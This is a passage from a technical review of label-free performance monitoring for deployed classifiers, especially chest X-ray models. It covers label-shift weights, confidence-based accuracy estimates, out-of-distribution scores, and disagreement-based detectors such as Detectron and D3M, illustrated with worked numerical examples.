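Every method had a much lower error than simply counting the model's predictions, which gave 50.1. RLLS was best without calibration, but EM and LEIP did better than RLLS once the calibration corrected for class bias. On MNIST with temperature scaling, LEIP did worse than EM in all nine comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it consistently outperforms EM.

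LEIP also depends on a model that is accurate and usually confident. The calibrated pneumonia model never gives a probability above 33.3%, so "no pneumonia" is the most probable class for every patient. LEIP would therefore estimate a prevalence of zero, whether the true figure was 10% or 20%.

Better estimates of the class frequencies do not always lead to better predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that, under a severe shift, adjusting the model slightly raised its accuracy but markedly lowered its average recall, the share of each class that it labels correctly, averaged over classes. The adjusted model predicts rare classes less often, so it misses more of their members. For a rare but dangerous disease, the harm from missed cases could outweigh the small gain in accuracy.

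### How uncertain are the weights?

A single estimate of the weights hides their uncertainty. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, calculate a confidence region that is valid at any sample size, provided that label shift holds. They put a confidence interval around every entry of C and every prediction frequency in μ, and keep all the non-negative weights that are compatible with these intervals. If underlines and overlines mark the lower and upper limits, the conditions are

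C̲w ≤ μ̅ and C̅w ≥ μ̲

Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible weight for each class. An earlier method instead inverted a matrix of intervals, which produced much wider intervals for the weights, typically about 1,900 times as wide with 200 classes.

The new intervals can still be wide. With 1,000 reference patients and 1,000 new ones, the 95% interval for the pneumonia weight in the example runs from about 0.7 to 4.1. It includes 1, so we cannot conclude that the prevalence has changed, even though the chi-squared test on the predictions was clearly significant. The region is conservative because each entry is handled separately, without using the constraint that the frequencies must add up to 1.

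Li and colleagues also tested the method on street images, with Singapore as the reference and Boston as the new setting. They used the weights to build sets of plausible labels that should include the true one 90% of the time. Even with the true weights, the sets fell short of 90%, a sign that objects of the same class looked different in the two cities. Sets based on the confidence region reached 90%, but only because the region was wide enough to absorb some of the error. This protection shrinks with larger samples, which narrow the region but don't make the label shift assumption more accurate.

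### Rare, confusable and new classes

When a class is rare, there are few labelled cases from which to estimate the model's error rates. In the opening example from Lipton and colleagues, 0.1% of the August images showed pneumonia, so a reference sample of 10,000 would contain about ten cases. If the model flagged eight of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%. The 5% rate of positive predictions in January would then be consistent with a prevalence anywhere from about 5% to 11%, even if the hospital knew the false-positive rate exactly.

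Li and colleagues' method can give a very rare class a lower limit of zero for every entry in its column of the matrix, which leaves the class's weight with no upper limit. They replace the zeros with tiny positive numbers and cap the weight at 500. The cap keeps the calculation finite but adds no information about the class. Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers of labelled cases from every class where possible.

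When the model confuses classes, the matrix is nearly singular, so quite different outcome frequencies produce almost the same predictions. If the pneumonia model flagged 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the estimator would divide by 0.10 instead of 0.70. An error of one percentage point in the share of positive predictions would then cause an error of ten points in the estimated prevalence. The usual warning sign is a low value for the matrix's smallest singular value, which is the smallest change in the prediction frequencies that a change of length 1 in the weights can produce. A hospital can calculate it from reference data before deployment. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the model for which this value is largest, and leaving all weights at 1 if it is below a set limit. Even a perfect classifier has a low value if one class is rare, because its smallest singular value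 equals the frequency of the rarest class.

If the model never predicts some class, the matrix is exactly singular. Using probabilities instead of hard predictions may solve the problem, since a class can receive a higher probability on its own members without ever being the most probable. Another option is to merge two classes, which is safe if the model cannot tell them apart, because it then makes the same predictions for any mix of them. If it can partly distinguish them, a change in their mix changes the predictions for the merged class and breaks the label shift assumption. The pseudo-inverse can also be used, but it gives only one of the many sets of weights that fit the predictions equally well, so it cannot recover the missing information.

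A class that is absent from the reference data violates the second condition, and the estimator attributes its members to the old classes. Suppose a new lung disease affects 10% of patients, the model flags 90% of them, and the prevalence of pneumonia stays at 10%. The model then flags

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.34

or 34% of patients, and the estimator again reports that pneumonia has doubled. Among all patients without pneumonia, the specificity has fallen to 0.722, exactly as in the earlier example.

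*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) extends EM with an extra class for outcomes absent from the reference data. It estimates the shares of all classes together from the inputs and the known labels, assuming a specific mathematical form for how the distribution of inputs differs between classes. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a new disease could not be distinguished from pneumonia if its images looked just the same.

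## Do low confidence and unusual inputs signal more errors?

A drop in a model's confidence often comes with a rise in its errors, but the drop tends to be smaller than the rise. Some models stay confident even while their accuracy collapses. Unusual inputs are a less direct sign of errors, because a model may still classify them correctly.

### Average confidence

A model's confidence in a prediction is the highest of its class probabilities. If the model is calibrated, predictions with a confidence of 0.90 are right 90% of the time. Its average confidence over a deployment window then estimates its accuracy without labels or extra training.

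However, the model must be calibrated on the new data, and calibration on the reference data does not guarantee this, even under covariate shift. The model in the importance-weighting example is right for 95% of patients in one group (A) and 70% in another (B). If 80% of the reference patients belong to group A and the model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every prediction, it is perfectly calibrated on the reference data, because its accuracy there is also 0.90. If the new data contain an equal mix of the two groups, its accuracy falls to 0.825, but its average confidence stays at 0.90.

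Temperature scaling on reference data reduces overconfidence but does not remove this problem. Garg and colleagues tested it on natural shifts in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that it cut the error of average confidence from 18 to 6 percentage points. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on another. For fluid around the lungs, the predicted and observed rates differed by about 18 points on average for one network and 10 for the other. A temperature chosen on data from the first system barely changed either figure.

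Zhang and colleagues also warn that scaling made the networks more confident in their wrong predictions in all four comparisons. This result doesn't depend on the shift, because the chosen temperatures were all below 1, which raises a model's confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. The temperatures were also uncertain, since they came from only 202 images. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), the calibration methods that performed best under shift were those that also used images unrelated to the task.

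Under covariate shift, a more direct remedy is to recalibrate the model for the new mix of inputs. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) does this for two-class models on tabular data with a method called PAPE. PAPE trains a domain classifier, converts its scores into importance weights, and recalibrates the model on the weighted reference cases. In the example above, this lowers the confidence from 0.90 to the correct 0.825. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy and two other measures across more than 900 combinations of US census datasets and models. PAPE has no guarantee under concept shift.

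### Two corrections, worked on ten cases

Other methods correct the model's confidence using its known accuracy on reference data. Suppose a model gets eight of ten reference cases right, and its confidences are as follows.

| Sample | Confidence in each of ten predictions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Deployment | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.87, 0.82, 0.78, 0.70, 0.61 | 0.85 |

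Average confidence predicts 85% accuracy on the new cases. This is higher than the 80% the model achieved on the old ones, even though it has become less confident.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the difference of confidences instead. Average confidence has fallen by 0.06, so the simplest version subtracts 0.06 from the reference accuracy and predicts 74%. This assumes that the model remains overconfident by the same amount, here 11 percentage points. A second version uses artificially altered images to estimate how much accuracy usually falls for a given fall in confidence.

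Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Eight reference predictions were right, so we choose a threshold that eight reference confidences exceed, such as 0.85. Six of the ten deployment confidences exceed it, so the predicted accuracy is 60%.

The method requires only that the number of reference cases below the threshold match the number of errors. The two cases below the threshold need not be the two errors, since the model might have been wrong at 0.97 and right at 0.73. The method assumes that the same threshold will also make the two counts match on the new data.

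### How accurate are the estimates?

Guillory and colleagues applied 12 types of network trained on ImageNet to six natural shifts, including sketches, artworks and video frames. Assuming accuracy had not changed gave accuracy estimates that were off by 23 percentage points on average. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced this error to 9.2 points, the simple difference of confidences reduced it to 7.2, and the version that learned from altered images reduced it to 5.0.

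Measures of how much the distribution of images had shifted were less useful. MMD gave an error of about 10 points, and a domain classifier's AUC did little better than assuming no change. But most of these measures worked well when the new shift was another artificial alteration, like those used to fit them. The size of a shift can therefore predict a loss of accuracy if similar shifts have occurred before, but the relation may not hold for a new kind of shift.

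Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on a wider range of data. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on reference data. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet photographs into broad classes, so the new data can contain kinds of animal or object that were not in the training data.

| Data | Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
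|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial damage to images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet | Artificial damage to images | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | Natural | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | Natural | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living-17 | Familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17 | New kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | New kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

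Average thresholded confidence was the most accurate of the three methods throughout, but an error of 14 or 20 points is too large for most monitoring. This failure was hard to predict from the results on familiar kinds of animal.

Confidence-based estimates of accuracy are even less accurate when models are confidently wrong about the new inputs. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because a classifier mislabeled them, and accuracy on it was 87 points lower on average. Guillory and colleagues found that estimates from average confidence were off by 48 points, and estimates from the difference of confidences were off by 39.

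Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, propose comparing a model's predicted probabilities with the class frequencies in its training data and treating the distance between them as a sign of errors. This method beat the confidence-based methods on a public radar dataset. But it relies on stable class frequencies, since a real rise in the number of targets would look like a rise in errors. False positives and false negatives could also cancel out.

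### Confident mistakes from misleading cues

A model may rely on a cue that accompanied the outcome in its training data but did not cause it. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), a model gave images of healthy lungs a higher average probability of a collapsed lung when they showed a drain than when they didn't, though both averages were below 0.25.

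Zhang and colleagues describe how one of their networks usually focused on the upper right lung when it correctly reported a collapsed lung with high confidence. It focused on the same region in all eight of its confident false positives. The evidence comes from a few heat maps, but it suggests how a model could remain confident while making mistakes at a new hospital where collapsed lungs have other causes.

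Garg and colleagues prove that average thresholded confidence can work even when a misleading cue causes the errors. To illustrate their argument, suppose a genuine sign favours the correct outcome by 0 to 100 points, spread evenly across cases. A cue adds 40 points when it agrees with the outcome and subtracts 40 when it does not. The model is right if the total is positive, and more confident the further the total is from zero.

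In the reference data, the cue is misleading for 10% of patients. The model gets 40% of these patients wrong, those whose genuine sign is weaker than 40, so its overall error rate is 4%. Totals between −20 and 20 also account for 4% of all patients, so the confidence threshold is 20 points from zero. Half of the errors have totals outside this range, but an equal number of correct predictions have totals inside it, so the estimated number of errors is correct. If the cue becomes misleading for half of all patients, both the true and the estimated accuracy fall to 80%.

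If the strongest signs also disappear, the method overestimates accuracy. When strengths run only from 0 to 50, it predicts 70% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 60%. There are now too few correct predictions below the threshold to offset the confident errors above it.

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, added a misleading cue to real X-rays. They drew two white bars on training images so that the presence or absence of the bars matched the diagnosis 80% of the time. When the bars matched the diagnosis less often in the test images, performance fell. The confidence-based estimates also fell, but not enough to match the drop in actual performance.

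### Estimating the whole confusion matrix

Accuracy does not distinguish missed disease from false positives. Flühmann and colleagues therefore estimate the full confusion matrix, using separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions. They set the positive threshold so that the share of positive reference predictions above it equals the share that were correct, and set the negative threshold the same way.

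Suppose the model flags 300 of 1,000 new patients as positive, and half of those positive predictions exceed the positive threshold. The method estimates 150 true positives and 150 false positives. If 95% of the 700 negative predictions exceed their own threshold, it estimates 665 true negatives and 35 false negatives. The estimated diagnostic sensitivity is then 150/185, or 81%, and the specificity is 665/815, or 82%.

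Researchers trained models for three conditions on each of three chest X-ray collections, then tested every model on all three. Averaged across all the estimation methods, accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points on data from the collection a model was trained on and by about 5 points on data from the others. The two-threshold method was the best overall across the performance measures.

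When Flühmann and colleagues changed the prevalence of fluid around the lungs from 38% to values between 5% and 95%, every method for estimating performance did poorly, because the model's confidence and the thresholds still reflected the old prevalence. They therefore recommend combining performance estimates with tests that detect a shift and identify its type.

### MOVAL and class-specific calibration

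A single correction can also fail because models are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose a model's "healthy" predictions have an average confidence of 97% and are right 93% of the time, while its "disease" predictions have an average confidence of 70% and are right 80% of the time. If 90% of predictions are "healthy", the model is overconfident by 2.6 points overall. Subtracting 2.6 points from every confidence makes the "disease" predictions even more underconfident. If half of all predictions later become "disease", and each kind keeps the same average confidence and accuracy, the corrected average confidence is 81% but the true accuracy is 86.5%. Subtracting 4 points from "healthy" confidences and adding 10 to "disease" confidences would give the correct accuracy.

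*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a tool called MOVAL. The tool fits a separate temperature, offset or threshold for each predicted class, and can also average several calibrated confidence scores. To estimate measures beyond accuracy, it needs a probability for every class, so it usually divides the probability not assigned to the most probable class equally among the others.

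They tested the class-specific corrections on two artificially imbalanced versions of standard photograph collections and on skin lesions from seven outside datasets. The table gives average errors in percentage points. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and the F1 score combines precision with diagnostic sensitivity.

| Measure | Same correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
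|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| AUC | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| F1 score | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Diagnostic sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |

The corrections helped on every measure, but the remaining errors for F1, sensitivity and precision are large. MOVAL did better at estimating how well models outline organs and lesions on MRI scans. For three-dimensional scans, its combined version had an error of 7.7 points for F1, compared with 16.1 for the best existing method. Li and colleagues chose different combinations of scores for different tasks and measures, and a new user would have to do the same.

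MOVAL's developers describe it as comparatively robust to changes in class frequency. However, in one test where the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the average error in estimated accuracy was still 21.7 points, down from 27.0. They advise against using the method when the population or labelling practice has changed, and suggest treating precision estimates as only indicative if the disease is very rare or its prevalence has changed. MOVAL is best suited to new scanners and imaging protocols, provided that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same.

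### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin m. For each case, the filter calculates 12 numbers from the model's outputs, such as the model's confidence and the gap between its two highest logits. A logistic regression, trained on separate labelled reference data, converts these numbers into a probability that the prediction is right. The filter then compares the average probability on the new data with the average on a reference test set.

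The null hypothesis is that the new average is lower by more than m, so the filter declares a model suitable only if there is enough evidence against a decline that large. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". A window that is too small therefore leads to no approval, whereas in an ordinary shift test it tends to lead to no alarm.

Suppose the average estimated correctness is 0.90 for 2,000 reference cases and 0.89 for 1,000 new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each sample and a margin of 0.03. The standard error of the difference is 0.0058, so the test statistic is

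t = (0.89 − 0.90 + 0.03) / 0.0058 = 3.4

and the filter declares the model suitable. With only 50 new cases, t falls to 0.9 and the result is inconclusive.

The significance level limits wrongful approvals only if the estimated probabilities are correct on average in both samples. If they are too high by δ_old on the reference data and δ_new on the new data, the user must replace m with

m′ = m + δ_old − δ_new

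In the example, if the estimates are accurate on the old data but four points too high on the new data, m′ is −0.01. The new average is 0.89, but it would have to exceed 0.91 for approval. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring δ_new on a small labelled sample from time to time. With 100 labels, the standard error would be about three points, as large as the margin.

The filter's designers tested it without this adjustment and with m = 0. On satellite images from new settings, it wrongly approved 1.8% of the models whose accuracy had fallen. It never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. That result comes from almost 29,000 experiments, but these reuse the same 46 batches of images in different combinations, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments would. The filter currently covers only accuracy, and its designers do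 not intend it for label shift.

### Scores for unusual inputs

Out-of-distribution scores measure how unusual a single input looks to the model. Three common scores use different parts of the network:

- **Maximum probability** is the model's confidence. A low value marks an input as unusual.
- **Energy** is −log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit of class k. A high value marks an input as unusual. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0, but the energies are about −10 and −5. Energy therefore keeps information about the overall size of the logits that the probabilities lose.
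- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input's embedding h lies from the nearest class average μ_c, allowing for the normal spread Σ of the embeddings:

  D² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

If two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 3 in the first adds 9 to D², but the same deviation in the second adds only 0.09.

A hospital can turn any of these scores into an alarm for a whole window of images by comparing the old and new scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or by counting how many new scores are extreme. Suppose 5% of reference images score above some threshold. We would then expect ten images in a window of 200 to score above it. If 20 do, the p-value is about 0.003 and the hospital should investigate.

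Pooling the scores does not solve the problem of familiar subgroups. In the earlier example, the model is right for 95% of patients in group A and 70% in group B. Suppose 5% of images from group A and 6% from group B have scores above the threshold. If group B grows from 20% to 80% of patients, accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, but the share of unusual images rises only from 5.2% to 5.8%. A test would need a window of nearly 9,000 images to detect this rise 80% of the time. If the scores had the same distribution in both groups, no window would be large enough.

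*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) compares groups of images rather than looking for individual unusual ones. A test on embeddings or a domain classifier can use any feature that separates the subgroups, whereas a pooled score reduces each image to one number, which may not distinguish the subgroups.

### Unusual does not mean wrong

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would reject some correct predictions and accept some wrong ones. The best score therefore depends on whether the user wants to find unusual inputs or errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) measured the share of unusual images that two scores, maximum probability and GradNorm, accept when each accepts 95% of ordinary images. Maximum probability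 did 27.5% worse than GradNorm when every ImageNet validation image counted as ordinary. It did 16.6% better when only correctly classified images counted, because it was no longer penalized for giving low scores to the model's errors.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared how well different scores detect errors on CIFAR-10. The AUC for separating wrong predictions from right ones was 0.92 for maximum probability and 0.82 for distance from the average embedding of the predicted class. Adding the distance to two confidence-based scores reduced their combined AUC from 0.92 to 0.88. The comparison used a single network and unshifted images, and the distance was simpler than Mahalanobis distance.

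An input's distance from the training data may be more useful than the model's confidence after a shift. Roschewitz (2023) explains in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that a model's probabilities reflect ambiguity between known classes but do not reliably reveal that an input is of an unfamiliar type. However, no single distance measure suits every shift. Li and colleagues note that the best one depends on the unusual inputs, which the user has not yet seen.

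## Does disagreement between models signal more errors?

When two models give the same input different labels, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of new inputs, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one model is wrong on 10% or more. Disagreement therefore reveals errors without outcome labels, but agreement is less informative because models that agree may all be wrong.

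### When disagreement matches the error rate

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trace the idea of estimating error from disagreement to Nakkiran and Bansal. They found in 2020 that two neural networks trained separately on the same data disagree about as often as each one errs, provided that the new inputs resemble the training data. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. Calibration means, for example, that among patients whose X-rays lead 80% of the networks to predict pneumonia, 80% have it.

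A network picked at random is then wrong for 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of these patients. Two networks picked at random also disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them. If only half of such patients at a new hospital have pneumonia, the error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%, but the networks still disagree on 32%.

Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular, because checking calibration on the new data requires the missing labels. They also find that groups of networks are less well calibrated where their members disagree more, which is where an error estimate matters most. And they show that the theorem doesn't require several networks, since it applies equally to the probabilities of a single model. Ordinary disagreement is therefore related to average confidence and has the same weakness.

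### When all the models make the same mistake

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, consider using a second model to check the deployed one. The check works if the second model agrees wherever the deployed model is right and disagrees wherever it is wrong. Because both models learn from the same data, the first condition usually holds approximately, but the second often fails. For example, if both models identify collapsed lungs by relying on chest drains, their shared mistakes make the estimated accuracy too high.

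A deep ensemble, a group of networks that differ only in their random starting points, can reveal some errors if its members guess differently on unfamiliar inputs. Chen and colleagues strengthen this effect over several rounds. In each round, they mark the inputs on which most of the ensemble disagrees with the deployed model, give those inputs labels that differ from the deployed model's predictions, and train a new ensemble partly on these labels. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs still unmarked at the end. Across 59 tasks, the method gave state-of-the-art estimates, and on one collection of wildlife photographs it cut the estimation error by at least 70%. Its guarantee requires the ensemble to be either right or divided on the deployed model's remaining mistakes, which nobody can confirm without labels.

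### Detectron

A detector can train models to disagree on the new inputs instead of relying on disagreement that arises by chance. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes one such method, called Detectron. If the reference data determine what a model should predict for the new inputs, a second model cannot disagree with the first on those inputs without also getting reference cases wrong. If the reference data do not determine those predictions, the second model can easily disagree without making such errors.

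The test has five steps:

1. Copy the deployed model f and continue training the copy, g, on the labelled training data. At the same time, reward it for contradicting f on the new inputs.
2. Stop if its performance on separate reference data falls by more than 5%.
3. Remove the new inputs on which g now disagrees with f, and train another copy on those that remain. Repeat until there are up to five copies.
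4. Calculate the disagreement rate, the share of new inputs on which at least one copy contradicts f.
5. Run the same procedure 100 times on unused reference samples of the same size. Raise an alarm if the rate for the new inputs exceeds the 95th percentile of these rates.

For a new input x and N classes, the loss that encourages disagreement is

loss = −[1/(N − 1)] × Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f's prediction

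where g_c(x) is the copy's probability for class c. It is lowest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over the other classes. With two classes, this amounts to training on the opposite label. With n new inputs, each loss has a weight of 1/(n + 1), which is meant to make contradicting all of them worth less than getting one more training case right.

A flexible network can memorise the new inputs and disagree with f on them even when the distribution hasn't changed. The comparison in step 5 accounts for this, since the copies can memorise reference samples just as easily. Detectron can therefore train on the whole window, whereas a domain classifier must set half of it aside. But if training goes on too long, the copies disagree with f on all the new inputs and all the reference samples, and the test can't detect a shift. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when disagreement on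 reference samples reaches about 50%.

A second version of Detectron averages the predictions of f and its copies and measures the entropy of the result, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. It then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the entropies for old and new inputs. This version is usually more sensitive, though the disagreement rate is easier to interpret.

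Detectron defines a shift as harmful if several models that do well on the reference data disagree more often on the new data. This doesn't always mean a loss of performance, because the deployed model may be the one that is right. There is some evidence that disagreement is linked to errors, because accuracy on the remaining CIFAR images rose as the copies removed the inputs they disagreed on. The result also depends on the type of model. If the true boundary between two classes is curved and the model can only draw straight lines, there may be no alternative line that fits the reference data, and Detectron misses the shift. With a very flexible model, even a small shift allows disagreement.

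### A limit on the error rate

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar contest to calculate how bad the error rate could be. They train a critic to agree with the deployed model on reference inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates:

Δ(f, h) = (disagreement of f and h on new data) − (disagreement of f and h on reference data)

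If h were the true labelling rule, disagreeing with it would mean making an error, so Δ would equal the rise in the error rate. The true rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

new error rate ≤ reference error rate + Δ(f, critic) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

where the first two terms on the right are measured on n_S reference inputs and n_T new ones, and the last term allows for sampling error.

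The model described earlier is right for 95% of patients in group A and 70% in group B. If group B grows from 10% to 50% of patients, the error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. A critic that disagrees with the model on every patient in group B does so for 10% of the old patients and 50% of the new ones, so Δ is 40 percentage points. Without the sampling term, the limit on the new error rate is 47.5%, which is correct but far above the true rate. The sampling term adds 4.8 points with 5,000 inputs in each sample and δ = 0.01. With only 68 new inputs, as in some of the paper's tests, it adds 19 points.

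The critic is a simple linear classifier that uses the deployed model's embeddings or logits. The argument for the assumption is that the true labels are not chosen to make a particular model look bad, so some simple critic should be able to make it look worse. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the limit being correct. The method therefore replaces a question about errors with one that may be easier to judge, but the new question cannot be answered from unlabelled data. The method fails under pure concept shift, where the distribution of inputs stays the same. Every critic then has a discrepancy of about zero, so the limit stays near the old error rate plus the sampling term, however many errors the model now makes.

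The table shows results from 11 image collections. The last two columns give the share of shifts where the true error rate did not exceed the method's figure. Domain-adversarial training is designed to remove features that distinguish old inputs from new ones.

| Method | Average gap from true error rate (points) | True rate within the figure, ordinary training | True rate within the figure, domain-adversarial training |
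|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
| Limit, using embeddings | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Limit, using logits | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| Limit, using logits, without sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 42% |

The gaps in the second column are for ordinary training. An unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time, so the confidence-based methods should not reach 100%. But at 12% and 30%, they usually overestimate accuracy. The fall from 99% to 75% happens because domain-adversarial training leaves the critic fewer features it can use to treat old and new inputs differently. The model can then make many errors that no critic imitates.

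Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, try to make the limit less pessimistic. When old and new inputs overlap, the critic must agree with the model on old cases and disagree with it on similar new ones. They use a domain classifier to reduce the reward for disagreement on new inputs that look like old ones, and report tighter limits that remain reliable on several datasets. They must also assume that the model's errors on familiar inputs make up no larger a share of the new data than of the old. The growth of group B breaks this assumption, because every patient belongs to a familiar group and the error rate still rises by ten points.

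### D3M

Detectron needs the training data and several new models for every window, which may be impractical for a hospital that cannot keep patient records on the device that runs the model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M, which does most of the work before deployment. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The model's last layer is Bayesian. For each input, it gives a normal distribution over the logits instead of a single set of them. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
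2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws 1,000 samples from held-out reference data, each the size of a deployment window. For each sample, it draws 5,000 sets of labels from the model's distributions and records the highest share that differs from the model's own predictions. This gives 1,000 values of the maximum disagreement.
3. **Deploy.** D3M calculates the maximum disagreement for a new window in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the reference values.

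Suppose each of 50 inputs has a 10% chance that a drawn label differs from the model's prediction. A typical set of labels differs on five inputs, but the most extreme of 5,000 sets differs on about 14, or 28%. If the chance rises to 20%, the most extreme set differs on about 21, or 42%.

D3M's published procedure draws labels separately for each input, so the maximum disagreement depends only on the model's uncertainty about each input. This makes D3M closer to a confidence test than to Detectron, which must find an alternative model that also fits the reference data. Confident mistakes, such as those caused by a misleading cue, would not raise the maximum.

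### Detection rates

Ginsberg and colleagues, and later Nguyen and colleagues, tested their methods on three shifts that lower performance. A network's accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1. On Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images used to detect the spread of cancer, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% when the images came from a new hospital. The AUC of a model based on decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70 on heart disease records from different countries. The table gives the percentage of trials with an alarm for windows of 10 and 50 inputs.

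| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 | 13 | 46 |
| Domain classifier | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 15 | 98 |
| Learned deep kernel | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 | 9 | 27 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23 | 74 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 32 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 13 | 64 |
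| Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 | 24 | 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |
| D3M | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 | 38 | 69 |

Detectron's advantage is greatest in very small windows. With ten Camelyon17 images, it detected the shift in 97% of trials, while the best earlier method did so in 42%. Small windows put some competitors at a disadvantage, including the learned kernel, which did much better on CIFAR-10.1 in the earlier test with about 2,000 images from each set. Ordinary deep ensembles did well on CIFAR-10.1, but counting their disagreements detected the new hospital in Camelyon17 in only 13% of trials, even with 50 images, possibly because the models in an ensemble made the same mistakes.

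The comparison between D3M and the other methods is less fair than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues give the significance level as 0.10, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues' table also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, which beat D3M at 50 inputs on all three datasets. They chose D3M's settings partly for their high detection rates on these shifts, and counted only runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%. A hospital can check the false-alarm rate before deployment but cannot tune a monitor on a future shift.

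D3M also varies a lot between training runs. On heart disease records, its detection rate with 50 patients averaged 69% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. With 200 patients, the average was 99% and the standard deviation was 1 point. A hospital would normally train one monitor, and without examples of harmful shifts it would not know whether its monitor was sensitive.

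One reason for this instability is that only the last layer is random, so the drawn labels tend to match the model's predictions. Nguyen and colleagues make the labels more varied by dividing the logits by a temperature before drawing them. If the temperature is too high, the reference values fit the calibration data too closely, and D3M raises an alarm for every window, whether or not it has shifted.

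### Hospital mortality

All three shifts in the table harm the model, so they cannot show whether a detector ignores harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether D3M does so on the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before July 2017 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M, using windows of 200 patients, raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They count alarms in these periods as false positives, although they would be benign alarms if the patients had changed.

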